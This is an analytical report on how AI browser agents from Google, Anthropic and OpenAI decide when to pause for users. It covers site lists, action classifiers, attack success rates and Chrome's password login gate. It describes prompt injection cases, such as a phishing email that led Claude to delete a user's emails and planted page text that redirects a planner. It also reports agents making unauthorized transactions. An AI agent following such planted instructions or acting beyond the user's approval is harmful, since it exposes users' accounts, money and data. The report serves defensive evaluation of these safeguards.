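New domains can also go unlabelled. Vallina and colleagues registered a domain, put a blog on it and asked each service to classify it. Only Forcepoint, Symantec and Webshrinker visited and labelled it at once. Some services accept requests to correct a label, but any change took several days, which led the researchers to suspect that a person had to review each request.

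The services are also slow to label their backlog of older domains. When the researchers rechecked 1,000 previously unlabelled domains per service, McAfee had labelled 88, FortiGuard 53 and OpenDNS 2. If a bank moves to a new web address after a merger, its customers could lose the prompt until Google notices the move and updates the list.

Faster corrections also carry a risk, because a site's owner may ask for a label that suits them. Vallina and colleagues give the example of an adult site that asks to be reclassified as an ordinary video site to avoid filters. A fraudulent investment platform could ask Google to remove it from the sensitive-site list, as could an honest shop with a good reason.

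### One site with many kinds of page

A list entry usually applies to a whole host or domain, although the pages on it may have little in common. Matic, Iordanou and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Sensitive URLs at Web-Scale*, measured this with Curlie, a directory in which volunteers categorize individual web pages. Of the domains with at least two pages in the directory, 58% had pages in more than one of Curlie's 16 broadest categories, so a single label for the whole domain would be wrong for at least one page.

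The figure can't be generalised to the whole web, because only about 4% of the hostnames in the data had two or more pages, and many of the largest were encyclopaedias, news sites or places where users build their own pages. A wrong category also may not matter for safety, such as when a sports page is labelled as news. Still, the sites with the most varied pages tend to be big and popular, so an agent will often visit them.

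Labelling subdomains separately could solve part of the problem. Vallina and colleagues give the example of Yahoo, which has search, sports news and webmail on separate subdomains, so a careful list could include only the webmail. In practice, the services they studied mostly gave subdomains the main domain's label. At OpenDNS, McAfee and FortiGuard, between 97% and 99% of subdomains had at least the same label as the domain above them.

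Chrome's lookup uses host names, so it can treat Yahoo's mail differently from its sports pages. It can't separate groceries from prescriptions when a supermarket handles both on the same host. Google must either list the supermarket and warn everyone who orders milk, or leave it off and let the agent open customers' prescriptions without a warning.

Some sensitive material is on sites that are not themselves sensitive. *The Silent Spill* (2026), a study of personal data exposed through web addresses, distinguishes a sensitive URL, which belongs to a protected category such as health, from a URL leak. A link to a scanned passport on an ordinary file-sharing service would be a URL leak, but a list of banks and clinics would not include that service.

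### Deciding what counts as sensitive

Matic and colleagues also built a classifier that judges individual pages. They took the sensitive categories from the European Union's data protection law: health, political beliefs, religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation. They collected 156,000 sensitive pages from Curlie to train it. Their best method used word frequencies in a page's text and was right at least 88% of the time. Methods that used only the address, title and description did worse. The classifier found 155 million sensitive pages, on more than 4 million domains, in a collection of about a billion English-language pages.

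A classifier with 88% accuracy would still cause many unnecessary prompts. Suppose it is right 88% of the time on both sensitive and harmless pages, and an agent visits a million pages, of which 50,000 are sensitive. The classifier would catch 44,000 of the sensitive pages and miss 6,000. It would also flag 114,000 of the 950,000 harmless pages, so about 72% of its warnings would be mistaken. The mistaken warnings would outnumber the correct ones because most pages are harmless.

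The legal categories don't fit a browser agent very well either. They were designed to stop companies from learning private facts about people, and they leave out finance. A public article about cancer counts as sensitive because visiting it could reveal an illness, but an agent can do little damage by reading it. A clinic's login page may contain hardly any medical words, although the records behind it matter much more. The danger from an agent depends on what it can see or do in the user's account, and the topic of a site's public pages is only a rough guide to that.

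People also disagree about which category a site belongs in. In an experiment by Vallina and colleagues, human labellers disagreed in 35.5% of cases. Matic and colleagues point out that the word "health" appears both on pages about HIV treatment and on pages about organic food. Whoever compiles a list has to decide whether a fitness tracker's website counts as medical, and Google and Anthropic could reasonably decide differently.

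Newer language models classify websites better but don't remove these difficulties. The August 2026 version of *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (Bozzolan, Calzavara and Cazzaro, 2025) tested five freely available models. Each model classified sites once from the address alone and once with permission to visit the site and read its text.

In the hardest test run by Bozzolan and colleagues, models assigned sites to 13 categories, and a site could belong to several. The researchers scored the answers by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of labels shared by the model's answer and the correct answer, divided by the number of different labels in both. If a site's only correct label is finance and the model answers finance and shopping, the score is 1/2. The best model scored up to 0.59 from the address alone and 0.71 when it could visit the site.

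The models did much better on the simpler question of whether a site belonged to a government. On sites whose address lacked an official ending such as .gov, they were right in 88% to 93% of cases from the address alone and 93% to 95% with a visit to the site. So a company could probably use a model to find most sites of one clearly defined kind, even if sorting the whole web proved difficult.

However, the best model in the category test took about 39 seconds per site on the researchers' hardware, which would be too long to wait each time an agent opens a page. A vendor could classify sites in advance and send browsers a list, but the list would miss any later changes. The models also read only a site's public text and did not log in, so they could not see what an agent could access through an account.

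An alternative would be to list every site where the user has an account. Web crawlers can already find login pages at scale, according to Bozzolan and colleagues. But such a list would include nearly every shop, forum and newspaper, so prompting for all of them would be close to asking about every new website, as OpenAI's cloud browser does by default.

### Email accounts

None of the three companies names email among its categories, although an email account may be the most valuable account a person has. An attacker who gets a password reset code from the mailbox, as in OpenAI's restaurant example, may be able to take over other accounts without the agent opening their sites. A prompt on a bank's website would not stop this, though many banks ask for more than an email code.

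Email also exposes the agent to untrusted text, since anyone who knows the address can send a message. In one of Anthropic's tests for the pilot, an email imitating an employer's security team asked for messages to be deleted. Before Anthropic added its new defences, Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. The whole attack took place in the mailbox, so a list that covered only banks would not have stopped it.

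Adding webmail to the list would interrupt some of the most popular tasks. Anthropic's staff used early versions of the extension to draft email replies and schedule meetings. A user who asks for help with their inbox has already decided to let the agent open it, so a prompt on arrival would add little. A check would be more useful later, when the agent opens a password reset message or sends something to a stranger, but a list of sites provides no way to single out those actions.

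### A trial of watch mode

A safeguard can also fail to appear on a site in a category the vendor has named. The software developer Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, tested Atlas on 22 October 2025, the day after OpenAI released it. Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, had just described watch mode, in which the agent pauses on a sensitive site if the user leaves the tab. Willison tried the agent on GitHub, where programmers store code, and on an online banking site. Watch mode did not seem to start on either, and Atlas kept navigating after he switched to another application.

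OpenAI's help page mentions only financial institutions, so the GitHub result is consistent with it, but the banking site should have counted. Willison doesn't name the bank, so it may not have been on OpenAI's list, or OpenAI may not yet have turned the feature on for everyone. Atlas may also have checked only whether the tab was active. Stuckey wrote that the user must keep the tab active, but a tab can stay active in its window while the user works in another program. In that case, Atlas would not have detected that Willison had switched programs.

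This trial shows that a user could not rely on the description alone. It was one person's quick test of two sites on a new product, so it can't establish how often watch mode failed. OpenAI has since withdrawn Atlas, so nobody can repeat the test on the finished product.

Atlas had another safeguard that did not depend on a list. In its logged-out mode, the agent did not use the browser's existing cookies and could not enter the user's accounts without specific approval. Even if OpenAI's list omitted a bank, the agent would have seen only what the bank's site shows to visitors who are not signed in. Without that approval, the agent also could not do anything that required an account. Willison thought this mode very smart, but he was uneasy about the logged-in mode because it left users to judge which sites and tasks were safe.

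### What the attack figures measure

In their help pages on these features, the companies don't state what share of banks or clinics their lists include, or how often the lists flag a harmless site. Anthropic comes closest, since it admits it has probably missed some sites and gives an address where users can report them. An outsider could estimate the coverage of banks by sending the agent to a random sample from a regulator's register and counting how many sites trigger a prompt. The same test on a sample of ordinary sites would show how often the agent prompts needlessly.

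Anthropic has published figures on how often prompt injection attacks succeed, which is a different question. Before the pilot, it tried 123 test cases based on 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without its new safety measures and 11.2% of the time with them. The tests used what Anthropic then called autonomous mode, where Claude worked with few confirmations, so the figures provide little evidence of how much a user's approval of each step would have helped. The 11.2% figure doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 123 cases, so Anthropic probably ran at least some of them more than once.

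The list was one of several changes between the two results. Anthropic had also rewritten Claude's general instructions and begun to add classifiers that look for suspicious instructions and unusual requests for data. It did not publish a test of the list alone, so the list's own effect can't be measured from the published results. In the example of the deleted emails, the improvement clearly came from something other than the list, because Claude now recognised the message as a likely phishing attempt.

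A separate test covered four types of attack that exploit how an agent reads a browser, such as form fields that people can't see or instructions in a tab's title. The success rate of these attacks fell from 35.7% to 0%, but Anthropic does not give the number of attempts. The first figure would fit 5 successes in 14 attempts, for example. If there were only 14 attempts, a result of zero would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 19%, at the 95% confidence level.

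In a post the day after Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2025) called the remaining 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such agents without fully reliable protection was wise. Anthropic also wanted the rate much closer to zero before a wider release.

Anthropic's current safety page reports an attack success rate below 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.8 in an internal test that combines attack techniques known to work. Claude has almost certainly become harder to attack, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable because both the model and the set of attacks have changed. The lower rate also can't be attributed to a stricter site list, because it reflects all the defences together and, according to the safety page, Claude was by then asking about financial sites instead of blocking them.

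Anthropic warns that new kinds of attack may succeed more often than those in its tests. Even at the tested rate, 10,000 attempts could produce up to eight successes, and an attacker who plants text on a popular page can reach 10,000 agents with little extra effort.

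## How an agent decides that an action is sensitive

A site list treats reading a balance and sending a transfer the same way if both happen on the same bank's site. To treat them differently, the software has to assess each action by working out what a click will do and how much harm it could cause.

### What makes an action consequential

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company's report on the risks and tests of its first browser agent, gives two criteria for judging an action: how much harm it could do to the user or others, and how easily someone could reverse it. When the agent is buying shoes, for example, searching for them and opening the checkout page commit the user to nothing, but completing the purchase can leave the user with the wrong pair, so OpenAI required a safeguard at that point. It considered some tasks, such as trading stocks, too risky for the agent to attempt.

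Google's and Anthropic's published lists suggest more specific reasons to treat an action as sensitive. It may cost money, be hard to reverse, disclose personal data, involve speaking for the user or change who has access to an account. The table gives an example of each, with the response that the companies' help pages describe.

| Reason for concern | Example | Chrome auto browse | Claude in Chrome |
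|---|---|---|---|
| Costs money | Placing an order | Hand over or confirm | Prohibited |
| Hard to reverse | Permanently deleting emails | Confirm, as a change to the user's data | Confirm in every mode |
| Discloses data | Entering a home address in a form | Confirm before submitting the form | Confirm in every mode, if the data may be sensitive |
| Speaks for the user | Sending a message | Confirm | Depends on the mode |
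| Changes access | Letting an app read the user's files | Not named | Confirm in every mode |

Only one of the five serious mistakes in an early OpenAI test involved a payment, although money is the most obvious reason to treat an action as sensitive. OpenAI gave Operator's model 100 typical requests with the safeguards off and found 13 errors, eight of which the user could have reversed within a few minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong person, two cases of labels removed from many emails at once, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong item in a food order.

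Reversibility also depends on timing. Anyone can correct the date in the reminder in a few seconds, but a user who trusts the wrong date may miss a dose before noticing the mistake.

### The User Alignment Critic

Google trains Chrome's planner, the model that proposes each action, on known prompt injection attacks. It also uses a technique called spotlighting, which directs the planner to give the user's instructions priority over the page's. Parker still considers the planner inherently vulnerable because it reads web pages. The User Alignment Critic therefore checks every action in the following way:

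1. The planner proposes an action, such as adding a T-shirt to the cart.
2. The critic receives metadata about the action but no unfiltered page content.
3. It judges whether the action serves the goal the user stated, and approves or vetoes it.
4. If the critic approves, Chrome performs the action. If it vetoes the action, it gives the planner feedback, and the planner tries a new plan. After repeated vetoes, the planner can return control to the user.

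Parker doesn't say what the metadata contains, but it probably includes at least the type of action and the site. Suppose the planner is shopping for the T-shirt and a planted product review contains an instruction to forward an email from the user's mailbox. The critic can veto this without reading the review, because forwarding an email has nothing to do with buying a shirt.

The critic is weaker when the harmful action resembles the right one. If a page tricks the planner into choosing an overpriced seller, the planner still proposes adding a T-shirt to the cart. A button labelled "Continue" might open the next page or place the order, and the critic may be unable to tell which without seeing the surrounding text.

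A web page may also influence the critic through the planner. If the metadata includes the planner's description of its action, a planner that has followed an instruction planted in the page could pass the critic a misleading description.

A separate classifier partly makes up for the critic's lack of access to page text. While the planner works, it checks each page for planted instructions and stops actions based on content that it classifies as a deliberate attack. Parker concedes that it can't flag everything.

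Users would still need confirmations even if the critic made no mistakes. If the user has asked the agent to buy a shirt, the critic should approve the purchase because it serves the goal, but the user may still want to see the price and delivery address first. Chrome therefore has separate checks for actions with consequences, whether or not they fit the task. Parker gives no figures for how many attacks the critic stops or how many harmless actions it vetoes.

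### The actions on Google's lists

Google's help page, in its version of late July 2026, gives examples of actions for which Gemini may ask the user to take over:

- Finalizing a financial transaction
- Accepting terms of service
- Creating an account

A second list gives examples of steps that Gemini aims to have the user confirm:

- Starting a task
- Sending communications
- Modifying the user's data
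- Submitting web forms
- Scheduling events
- Opening sites with highly sensitive financial or health data

The actions on the first list all commit the user to something, usually a payment or a contract. Google may want a person to make such commitments, although it doesn't give a reason.

Only the last item on the second list relies on a list of sites. Most of the others require a judgement about what the agent is doing. For example, a search box and a mortgage application are both technically web forms, but if Chrome asked before submitting every form, the user would have to approve every search. Adding a shirt to a cart also modifies the user's data, but Google presents filling a cart as a normal use of the agent.

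Google warns that these judgements can be wrong. Gemini may make unwanted purchases, or it may prompt the user to take over a step that it could normally do itself. Google holds the user responsible for what the agent does, including unexpected purchases.

### Claude's permission modes

Claude in Chrome lets the user choose how much to check. Anthropic's permissions guide, in its version of 12 November 2026, describes three modes.

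| Mode | Who checks an ordinary action | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Manually approve | The user | Claude waits for approval |
| Automatically approve | Claude's own screening | The action runs, or Claude blocks it or asks the user |
| Skip all approvals | Nobody | The action runs |

Manual mode works differently in the extension's two side panels. In the older one, the user approves a plan listing the websites and the approach, and Claude then works independently within it. In the newer one, Claude asks before each action instead of presenting a plan. If the user allows everything on a website, most later prompts there disappear.

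Automatic mode is the default in the newer panel. One classifier checks incoming content for planted instructions, and another checks each action before it runs. If an action looks unsafe, Claude blocks it, then looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user. After repeated blocks, Claude goes back to asking before every step. Chrome's planner can also return control to the user after repeated vetoes, but it then gives up the task, while Claude continues under closer supervision.

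The screening also uses computing power. In the 30 August 2026 version of the guide, Anthropic warned that automatic mode used more of a subscriber's allowance than the other modes. This warning is not in the November version.

Anthropic says it tested the screening extensively and had outside security experts try to get dangerous actions past it, but the guide gives no error rate. Anthropic advises users to supervise the agent closely, or switch to manual mode, when the work involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. This advice matters most for messages, because sending one is not on Anthropic's list of actions that always need permission. In automatic mode, the agent could send an email without asking the user if the screening rates the action as low-risk.

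The actions that need explicit permission in every mode are:

- Changing permission settings
- Granting authorizations
- Entering potentially sensitive information into a website
- Permanently deleting emails, files or messages

A further list contains actions that Claude may not take even with permission: making purchases or other financial transactions, trading, giving financial advice, creating accounts, handling card or identity data, downloading files from untrusted sources, modifying system files and carrying out instructions from emails or web content.

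Anthropic has moved actions between these lists. Permanent deletion was still prohibited in late August 2026, but by November Claude could do it with permission. According to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*, Claude could make purchases with the user's confirmation during the 2025 pilot, but it may no longer make them at all. Reversibility alone can't explain this ranking, since a buyer can return most goods but may never recover a deleted email. Anthropic may have allowed deletion because users wanted help clearing out their inboxes, and prohibited purchases because they attract fraud.

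Anthropic's pages also conflict on whether Claude may enter sensitive data. The safety page, in its version of 21 November 2026, lists this as prohibited, but the permissions guide allows it with the user's approval. A user who wants Claude to enter a date of birth in a form can't tell from the two pages which rule applies.

The prohibitions are less reliable than a block on a website because Claude has to recognise when an action is prohibited, such as a click that will buy something. A button labelled "Start free trial" may begin a paid subscription a month later. In "Skip all approvals" mode, the rule against purchases presumably depends only on Claude's training and instructions.

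### How often OpenAI's agents ask

In January 2025, OpenAI tested its Operator agent on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. OpenAI reported an average recall of 92%, where recall is the share of actions needing confirmation for which the agent asked for it.

OpenAI did not publish the results for each category, so the 92% average could hide weak ones. For example, the average would also be 92% if Operator had asked every time in 18 of the categories but only 20% of the time in the other two.

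OpenAI also estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. But a prompt prevents a mistake only if the user notices the problem and refuses. If mistakes were equally common among the actions Operator asked about and the ones it missed, users would have had to catch about 98% of the mistakes they were shown (0.92 × 0.98 ≈ 0.90). OpenAI therefore seems to have assumed very attentive users, though it doesn't explain how it arrived at the estimate.

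OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports a recall of 91.0% for Operator's successor, compared with 90.8% and 92.1% for two versions of Operator. OpenAI considers the 91.0% an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were false negatives, which apparently means that the test wrongly counted them as misses. In a separate test of critical actions, the figures were 100% for financial transactions and for changes to permissions, and 99.9% for high-stakes communications.

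During training, OpenAI's earlier models learned a single policy for when to ask the user for confirmation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), newer models instead learn to follow a written policy that OpenAI puts in the system message, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. OpenAI can therefore correct the policy without retraining the model. Developers who build products on the model can add rules, while OpenAI keeps a separate policy for high-risk actions. The design would also let users set stricter rules for themselves, but OpenAI did not offer this when it released GPT-5.4.

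OpenAI introduced a new version of the test with GPT-5.4 and used it again in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The scores for Terra, one of the GPT-5.6 models released in summer 2026, come from a summary by Tabbit.

| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes communications | General confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
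| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

These scores presumably also measure how often the model asks when it should, but the test has changed, so we can't tell from them whether GPT-5.4 was better than ChatGPT agent. Within the table, the general score has hardly changed. The models may still miss about one in 17 ordinary confirmations, or the test may still contain wrongly marked cases. Because the scores are rounded, a 1.00 could include up to one miss in 200.

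OpenAI's agents also did not always follow stricter rules that forbid an action, and these can fail about as often as rules that require the agent to prompt the user. Operator was supposed to refuse banking transactions and other high-stakes tasks, and did so 94% of the time in OpenAI's test. In a later OpenAI test of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, ChatGPT agent refused 89% of the time, compared with 92% and 98% for the two versions of Operator.

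OpenAI also tests what its agents do, separately from how often they ask. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra, a model released in September 2026, as significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, to carry out unauthorized transactions or lose data in realistic browsing and office tasks. Tenten, a site for developers, reports that in OpenAI's internal safety test of computer use, the rate of unintended behaviour fell from 22.0% with Sol to 2.4% with Astra. With an extra check called Auto-Review, the rates were 4.3% for Sol and 1.8% for Astra.

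By these figures, the extra check removed about 80% of Sol's unintended behaviour but only 25% of Astra's. The mistakes a better model still makes may also be harder for an automatic reviewer to recognise. If so, adding a reviewer to an already careful agent might help only a little.

### WebGuard

OpenAI tests its models against its own policy. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models from several companies could assign one of three risk labels to a proposed action on a given web page.

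| Label | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Trivial effects that the user can undo at once | Following a link, typing a review without posting it |
| Low | Minor, reversible effects on the user alone | Adding an item to a cart, logging out |
| High | Significant or irreversible effects, or legal, financial or ethical risks | Posting the review, sending an email, deleting an account |

Trained annotators spent up to an hour on each of 193 real websites, looking for actions that change something. They recorded a screenshot and a label for each action, and carried out an action only if they could not otherwise tell what it would do. Three reviewers then checked the labels. The collection has 4,939 actions, about 22% of them high-risk.

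Without special training, most models missed more than half of the high-risk actions. OpenAI's GPT-4o caught between 24% and 55% of them, depending on the set of websites and on whether it received a screenshot or a text version of the page. OpenAI's o3 caught between 26% and 51%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how the agents people use now would perform.

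Zheng and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, in which the model works through a problem before it answers. With extended thinking, it caught fewer high-risk actions in six of eight comparisons and more in one. The researchers suggest that reasoning models tend to underestimate risk.

The small model GPT-4o-mini had the highest recall of the untrained models, catching between 56% and 80% of high-risk actions. But in one of the two input formats, it labelled at most 22% of low-risk actions correctly. It probably called many of them high-risk. That would catch more dangerous actions and so raise recall, but it would also interrupt the user unnecessarily, such as when they add something to a cart, and recall doesn't measure those interruptions.

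The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on 1,982 of the labelled actions. The table shows the share of high-risk actions the model caught before and after training.

| Test set | Actions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| New actions on familiar sites | 495 | 20% | 83% |
| New sites of a familiar kind | 650 | 21% | 90% |
| Rarely visited sites | 143 | 14% | 86% |
| New kinds of site (social and entertainment) | 1,669 | 22% | 67% |

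Training made a large difference, which may partly explain why Operator asked for confirmation 92% of the time even though it was built on GPT-4o. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask, but had also tested it on different actions.

Even the trained model missed a third of the high-risk actions on kinds of site it had not seen in training. This matters because a browser agent can end up on any site. The result for rarely visited sites is less certain because, judging from the percentages, that set appears to contain only about 50 high-risk actions.

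The errors also included false alarms. A model might label a "Checkout" button as high-risk although it only opens the next page. Models also flagged steps in the middle of a US passport application, where nothing is final until the applicant clicks the submit button. In both cases, the model relied on the wording or subject of the page and did not predict what the click would do. An agent with this fault would ask the user for confirmation at the checkout button and again when placing the order.

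Zheng and colleagues did not include attacks in their test. An attacker who controls a page can choose the wording of its buttons, so a model that relies on wording would probably do worse on a malicious site.

### What the error rates mean over 100 actions

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, mostly scrolling, following links and typing, and 5 of them are consequential. The user's experience depends on both recall, which is the share of the 5 consequential actions that trigger a prompt, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of the 95 harmless actions that do. The number of missed actions is 5 × (1 − recall), and the number of needless prompts is 95 × the false-alarm rate.

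OpenAI's published results for confirmations don't include a false-alarm rate, so the rates in this table are only illustrations.

| Recall | False-alarm rate | Consequential actions missed | Needless prompts | Share of prompts that were needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 2 | 1.9 | 61% |
| 92% | 2% | 0.4 | 1.9 | 71% |
| 92% | 10% | 0.4 | 9.5 | 33% |
| 99% | 20% | 0.05 | 19 | 21% |

At 92% recall, an agent that faces five consequential actions each morning misses 0.4 of them on average, or two every five mornings. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one on a given morning is 1 − 0.92⁵, or about 34%.

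As with the classifier for sensitive pages, a modest false-alarm rate has a large effect. At 10%, two in three prompts are unnecessary. WebGuard can't be used to measure this effect directly, because its annotators deliberately looked for actions that change something, so high-risk actions are probably much more common in its data than in ordinary browsing.

A developer can usually raise recall by making the agent more cautious, but this also causes more false alarms. Moving from the second row to the last prevents 0.35 misses per morning and adds about 17 needless prompts, or 49 for each miss prevented. Most of those misses would have done no harm, because the agent usually does what the user wanted. If it gets one consequential action in ten wrong, the user would answer about 490 extra prompts for each additional mistake they had a chance to stop.

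Whether it is worth answering 490 prompts to avoid a mistake depends on how serious the mistake is. Few people would do it to avoid a wrong item in a food order, but many would to avoid losing their savings. Zheng and colleagues propose letting users choose whether the agent pauses for low-risk actions too or only for high-risk ones.

Developers can also aim for higher recall on the worst actions. OpenAI's separate scores for financial transactions suggest that it does this. Suppose one of the five consequential actions is a payment. An agent that always asks before payments and asks 94% of the time before the other four has an average recall of about 95%. An agent that asks 95% of the time before all five has about the same average, but it would make about one payment in 20 without asking.

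## Signing in with the browser's own password manager

The agent has a dedicated action for logging in with a saved password, so Chrome can ask the user whenever Gemini requests it. By contrast, Chrome has to guess whether a button labelled "Continue" will spend money.

The agent fills in most forms by typing. The typing action defined in Chromium (2025) includes the text itself, so Gemini must have access to whatever it types. If the agent typed passwords this way, a malicious page could get the model to enter one on the wrong site or repeat it in a message. With the login action, Gemini only requests a sign-in from Chrome, and Google Password Manager supplies the password.

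The first sign-in of a task goes roughly as follows:

1. The agent reaches a login page and requests the login action.
2. Chrome asks the password manager for saved logins that match the page.
3. The Gemini panel shows the matching logins in a picker, and the task waits for the user.
4. The user picks a login and lets Gemini use it once or always.
5. The password manager fills in the form, after checking the user's identity if Chrome requires it.
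6. Chrome gives Gemini a result code, and the agent continues on the page that follows.

The task keeps control of the tab while the user looks at the picker, according to the interface Chromium (2025) defines between the agent's actions and the rest of the browser. The sign-in gate is therefore a confirmation rather than a handover, because the user answers a question but Chrome carries out the login. On a listed bank's site, the user also has to answer the sensitive-site dialog, so they may see two prompts before the agent sees the account.

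### Choosing a login

For each saved login, Chrome sends the panel an ID number, the username, the login's site or app, and the origin of the request. These messages, defined in Chromium (2025), have no password field. When the user chooses a login, the panel sends back its ID number, and the browser uses it to find the login.

The password also seems to stay out of the code that runs the agent. In an early version of Chromium's tests for the agent's tools (Chromium, 2025), the login service receives the tab, the chosen login and an instruction on whether to remember the permission, and it returns only a status. The test's login has a username, a site and a type, but no password.

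The panel does receive usernames, many of which are email addresses. Google promises only that the password manager does not share passwords with Gemini.

If the user has several accounts on a site, Chrome lists the one it ranks as the best match first, but the user chooses which to use. This matters if, for example, a couple share a computer and both have an account at the same shop. Someone who always clicks the top entry could sign the agent in to the wrong account, and the agent might then send a parcel to the wrong person.

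If the user closes the picker without choosing, the panel's reply contains no ID number, so the password manager has nothing to fill in. If the panel reports an error, Chrome must ignore any choice in the same reply, so an error cannot count as permission. If there is no panel to show the picker, the agent's June 2026 code returns an empty reply, as if the user had closed the picker.

That code also contains an exception for a prototype connected with Chrome's password checkup. When Google turns the prototype on, another part of the browser can choose the login instead of the user. Judging by its name, the prototype appears to be for fixing weak or leaked passwords, and the exception probably plays no part in an ordinary auto browse task.

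### What Gemini learns from the attempt

Chrome reports each login attempt with a code. If something went wrong, it adds a short message in English. The table shows the most important failures that Chromium distinguishes.

| What happened | What has to happen next |
|---|---|
| No saved login was available | The user signs in personally, or the agent manages without the account |
| The page was not a login page | The agent opens the login page first |
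| Chrome entered the login, but the site needs another action | The agent or the user completes the remaining step |
| Chrome found no username or password field to fill | The agent looks for another form, or the user takes over |
| A rule, such as an employer's policy, forbids the password manager on the page | The user signs in another way, if the employer allows it |
| The page changed before Chrome could fill in the chosen login | The agent starts the login again |
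| The user must verify their identity, but the tab is in the background | The user brings the tab to the front |
| The identity check failed | The user tries again, unless they cancelled it on purpose |

A failure also stops any further actions that Gemini sent in the same batch. For example, if the batch contained a login followed by a click on the order history, Chrome would not attempt the click if the login failed.

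The list has no separate code for when the user closes the picker, so Gemini may be unable to distinguish a refusal from a technical problem unless the message explains it. An agent that mistakes a refusal for a fault could repeat the request, and a user who has to refuse several times might eventually give in. The list also has no code for a password that the site rejects, so the agent presumably has to read the site's error message to find out.

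The identity check uses the device's screen lock, such as a fingerprint or a PIN. It confirms that the person at the computer can unlock the device, which helps if somebody else sits down at an unlocked laptop and asks Gemini to open the owner's accounts. It does little against a malicious web page, because the rightful user is the one completing the check and may believe the login is part of the task.

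### Logins with several steps

Many sites ask for the username on one page and the password on the next. Chromium keeps the user's chosen login for the rest of the task so that Chrome doesn't have to show the picker on both pages. "One-time" permission therefore lasts for the whole task rather than a single form. If the site logged the user out halfway through, the agent could probably sign in again without asking.

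The code for a login that needs another action covers cases where the password alone isn't enough. The agent may need to click another button, or the site may send a security code to the user's phone, in which case the user would normally have to enter it. If the site emails the security code instead and the agent can read the user's mailbox, the agent might be able to fetch it. The second factor would then no longer guarantee that a person took part in the login.

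The June 2026 code also handles federated login, in which a site accepts an account from another company, such as Google, instead of asking for its own password. This kind of login relies mostly on the user's session with the other company. Chrome translates the outcome into the same result codes.

### One-time and permanent permission

Chrome grants one-time permission unless the user changes the setting in the picker. If the user chooses to always allow the login, the panel doesn't have to show the picker the next time the agent needs that login.

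Chrome saves the permanent permission with the login. In version 148, Chrome's format for synced passwords (Chromium, 2012) gained a field that records whether the user has approved a login for agents. Chrome copies this field between the user's devices as part of the encrypted data, so permission given on a desktop computer should also apply on a laptop that syncs the same passwords.

Each username on a site has its own entry, so approving a personal account doesn't approve a work account on the same site. The approval is a yes or no, with no expiry date and no limit on what the agent may do after signing in, so a user who approves a login to look up one invoice also approves it for every later task.

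Changing the password probably does not cancel the permission. Chromium identifies an entry by the site, the username and the form's fields, so the entry stays the same when the password changes. According to a comment in the file, Chrome must clear old warnings about a password when the user updates it, but there is no such instruction for the agent's permission.

To withdraw the permission, the user opens Google Password Manager from Chrome's menu and goes to its settings. A list under "Gemini can sign in for you" shows the sites where the user has allowed automatic sign-in, each with a delete button.

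Deleting a site from this list doesn't log the user out. The password manager controls the next login, but the website's cookie keeps the current session active. Google doesn't describe an automatic logout at the end of a task either. To keep the agent out of an account immediately, the user also has to log out on the website.

For the same reason, one-time permission can give the agent access for much longer than one task. Suppose a user gives the agent a daily task at a shop that keeps customers signed in for 14 days, and another at a bank that logs them out after ten minutes without activity. With one-time permission, the picker appears once in two weeks at the shop and 14 times at the bank. Choosing permanent permission on the first day would save 13 prompts at the bank and none at the shop.

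Users are therefore most tempted to choose permanent permission on sites that log them out quickly, which are often the sites where they have the most to lose. A user who has given permanent permission still has to confirm a bank's site in each task if it is on Google's sensitive-site list. If it isn't, as might happen with a small credit union, the agent can open the site and sign in without any prompt.

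### Related domains

A company may use different domains for its shop and its login page, or for different countries. Asking for permission on each would confuse users who think of them as one account. So when the user picks a login, Chrome can look up which other sites are "strongly affiliated" with the current one. It uses its affiliation service, which tracks websites and apps that belong together.

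The June 2026 code first looks for a login the user chose for exactly the same origin during the task. If it finds none, it checks whether the new origin is affiliated with one where the user has already chosen a login. For example, a user might choose a login on shop.example before the agent is sent to shop-accounts.example. If the affiliation service connects the two, the agent can use the login there without a second prompt.

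Chrome counts only websites for this purpose and ignores affiliated Android apps. If the lookup fails, the permission stays limited to the original address. Google can turn the whole feature off with a setting.

This is looser than the rule for sensitive sites. A user who confirms bank.example in the site dialog has to confirm login.bank.example separately, but permission to use a password can extend to a different domain. The difference makes some sense, because a company that runs both domains would usually have the password anyway. But the user sees only one address when giving permission, and has to rely on Google's data for the others.

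### What the gate protects

The gate protects the password well because Gemini doesn't need to receive it. An attacker who takes control of the agent is therefore mostly limited to what they can get it to do in the user's browser. If they had the password, they could also sign in from another computer at any time and try it on the victim's other accounts.

The password manager also checks the address, which people often fail to do. A fake shop can copy the real one's logo and layout, but its address won't match the one saved with the login. The password manager would find no saved login for it, even if the fake page had convinced both Gemini and the user. The check for a changed page prevents a related trick, in which a page opens a different site while the user is still looking at the picker.

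The protection also depends on how Chrome handles the form afterwards. Many login forms have a button that reveals the password, and an agent that sees the page as images or text could in principle click it and read the password. The login action can't prevent this, so the part of Chrome that captures pages for Gemini has to hide the field's contents.

### The same account, signed in and signed out

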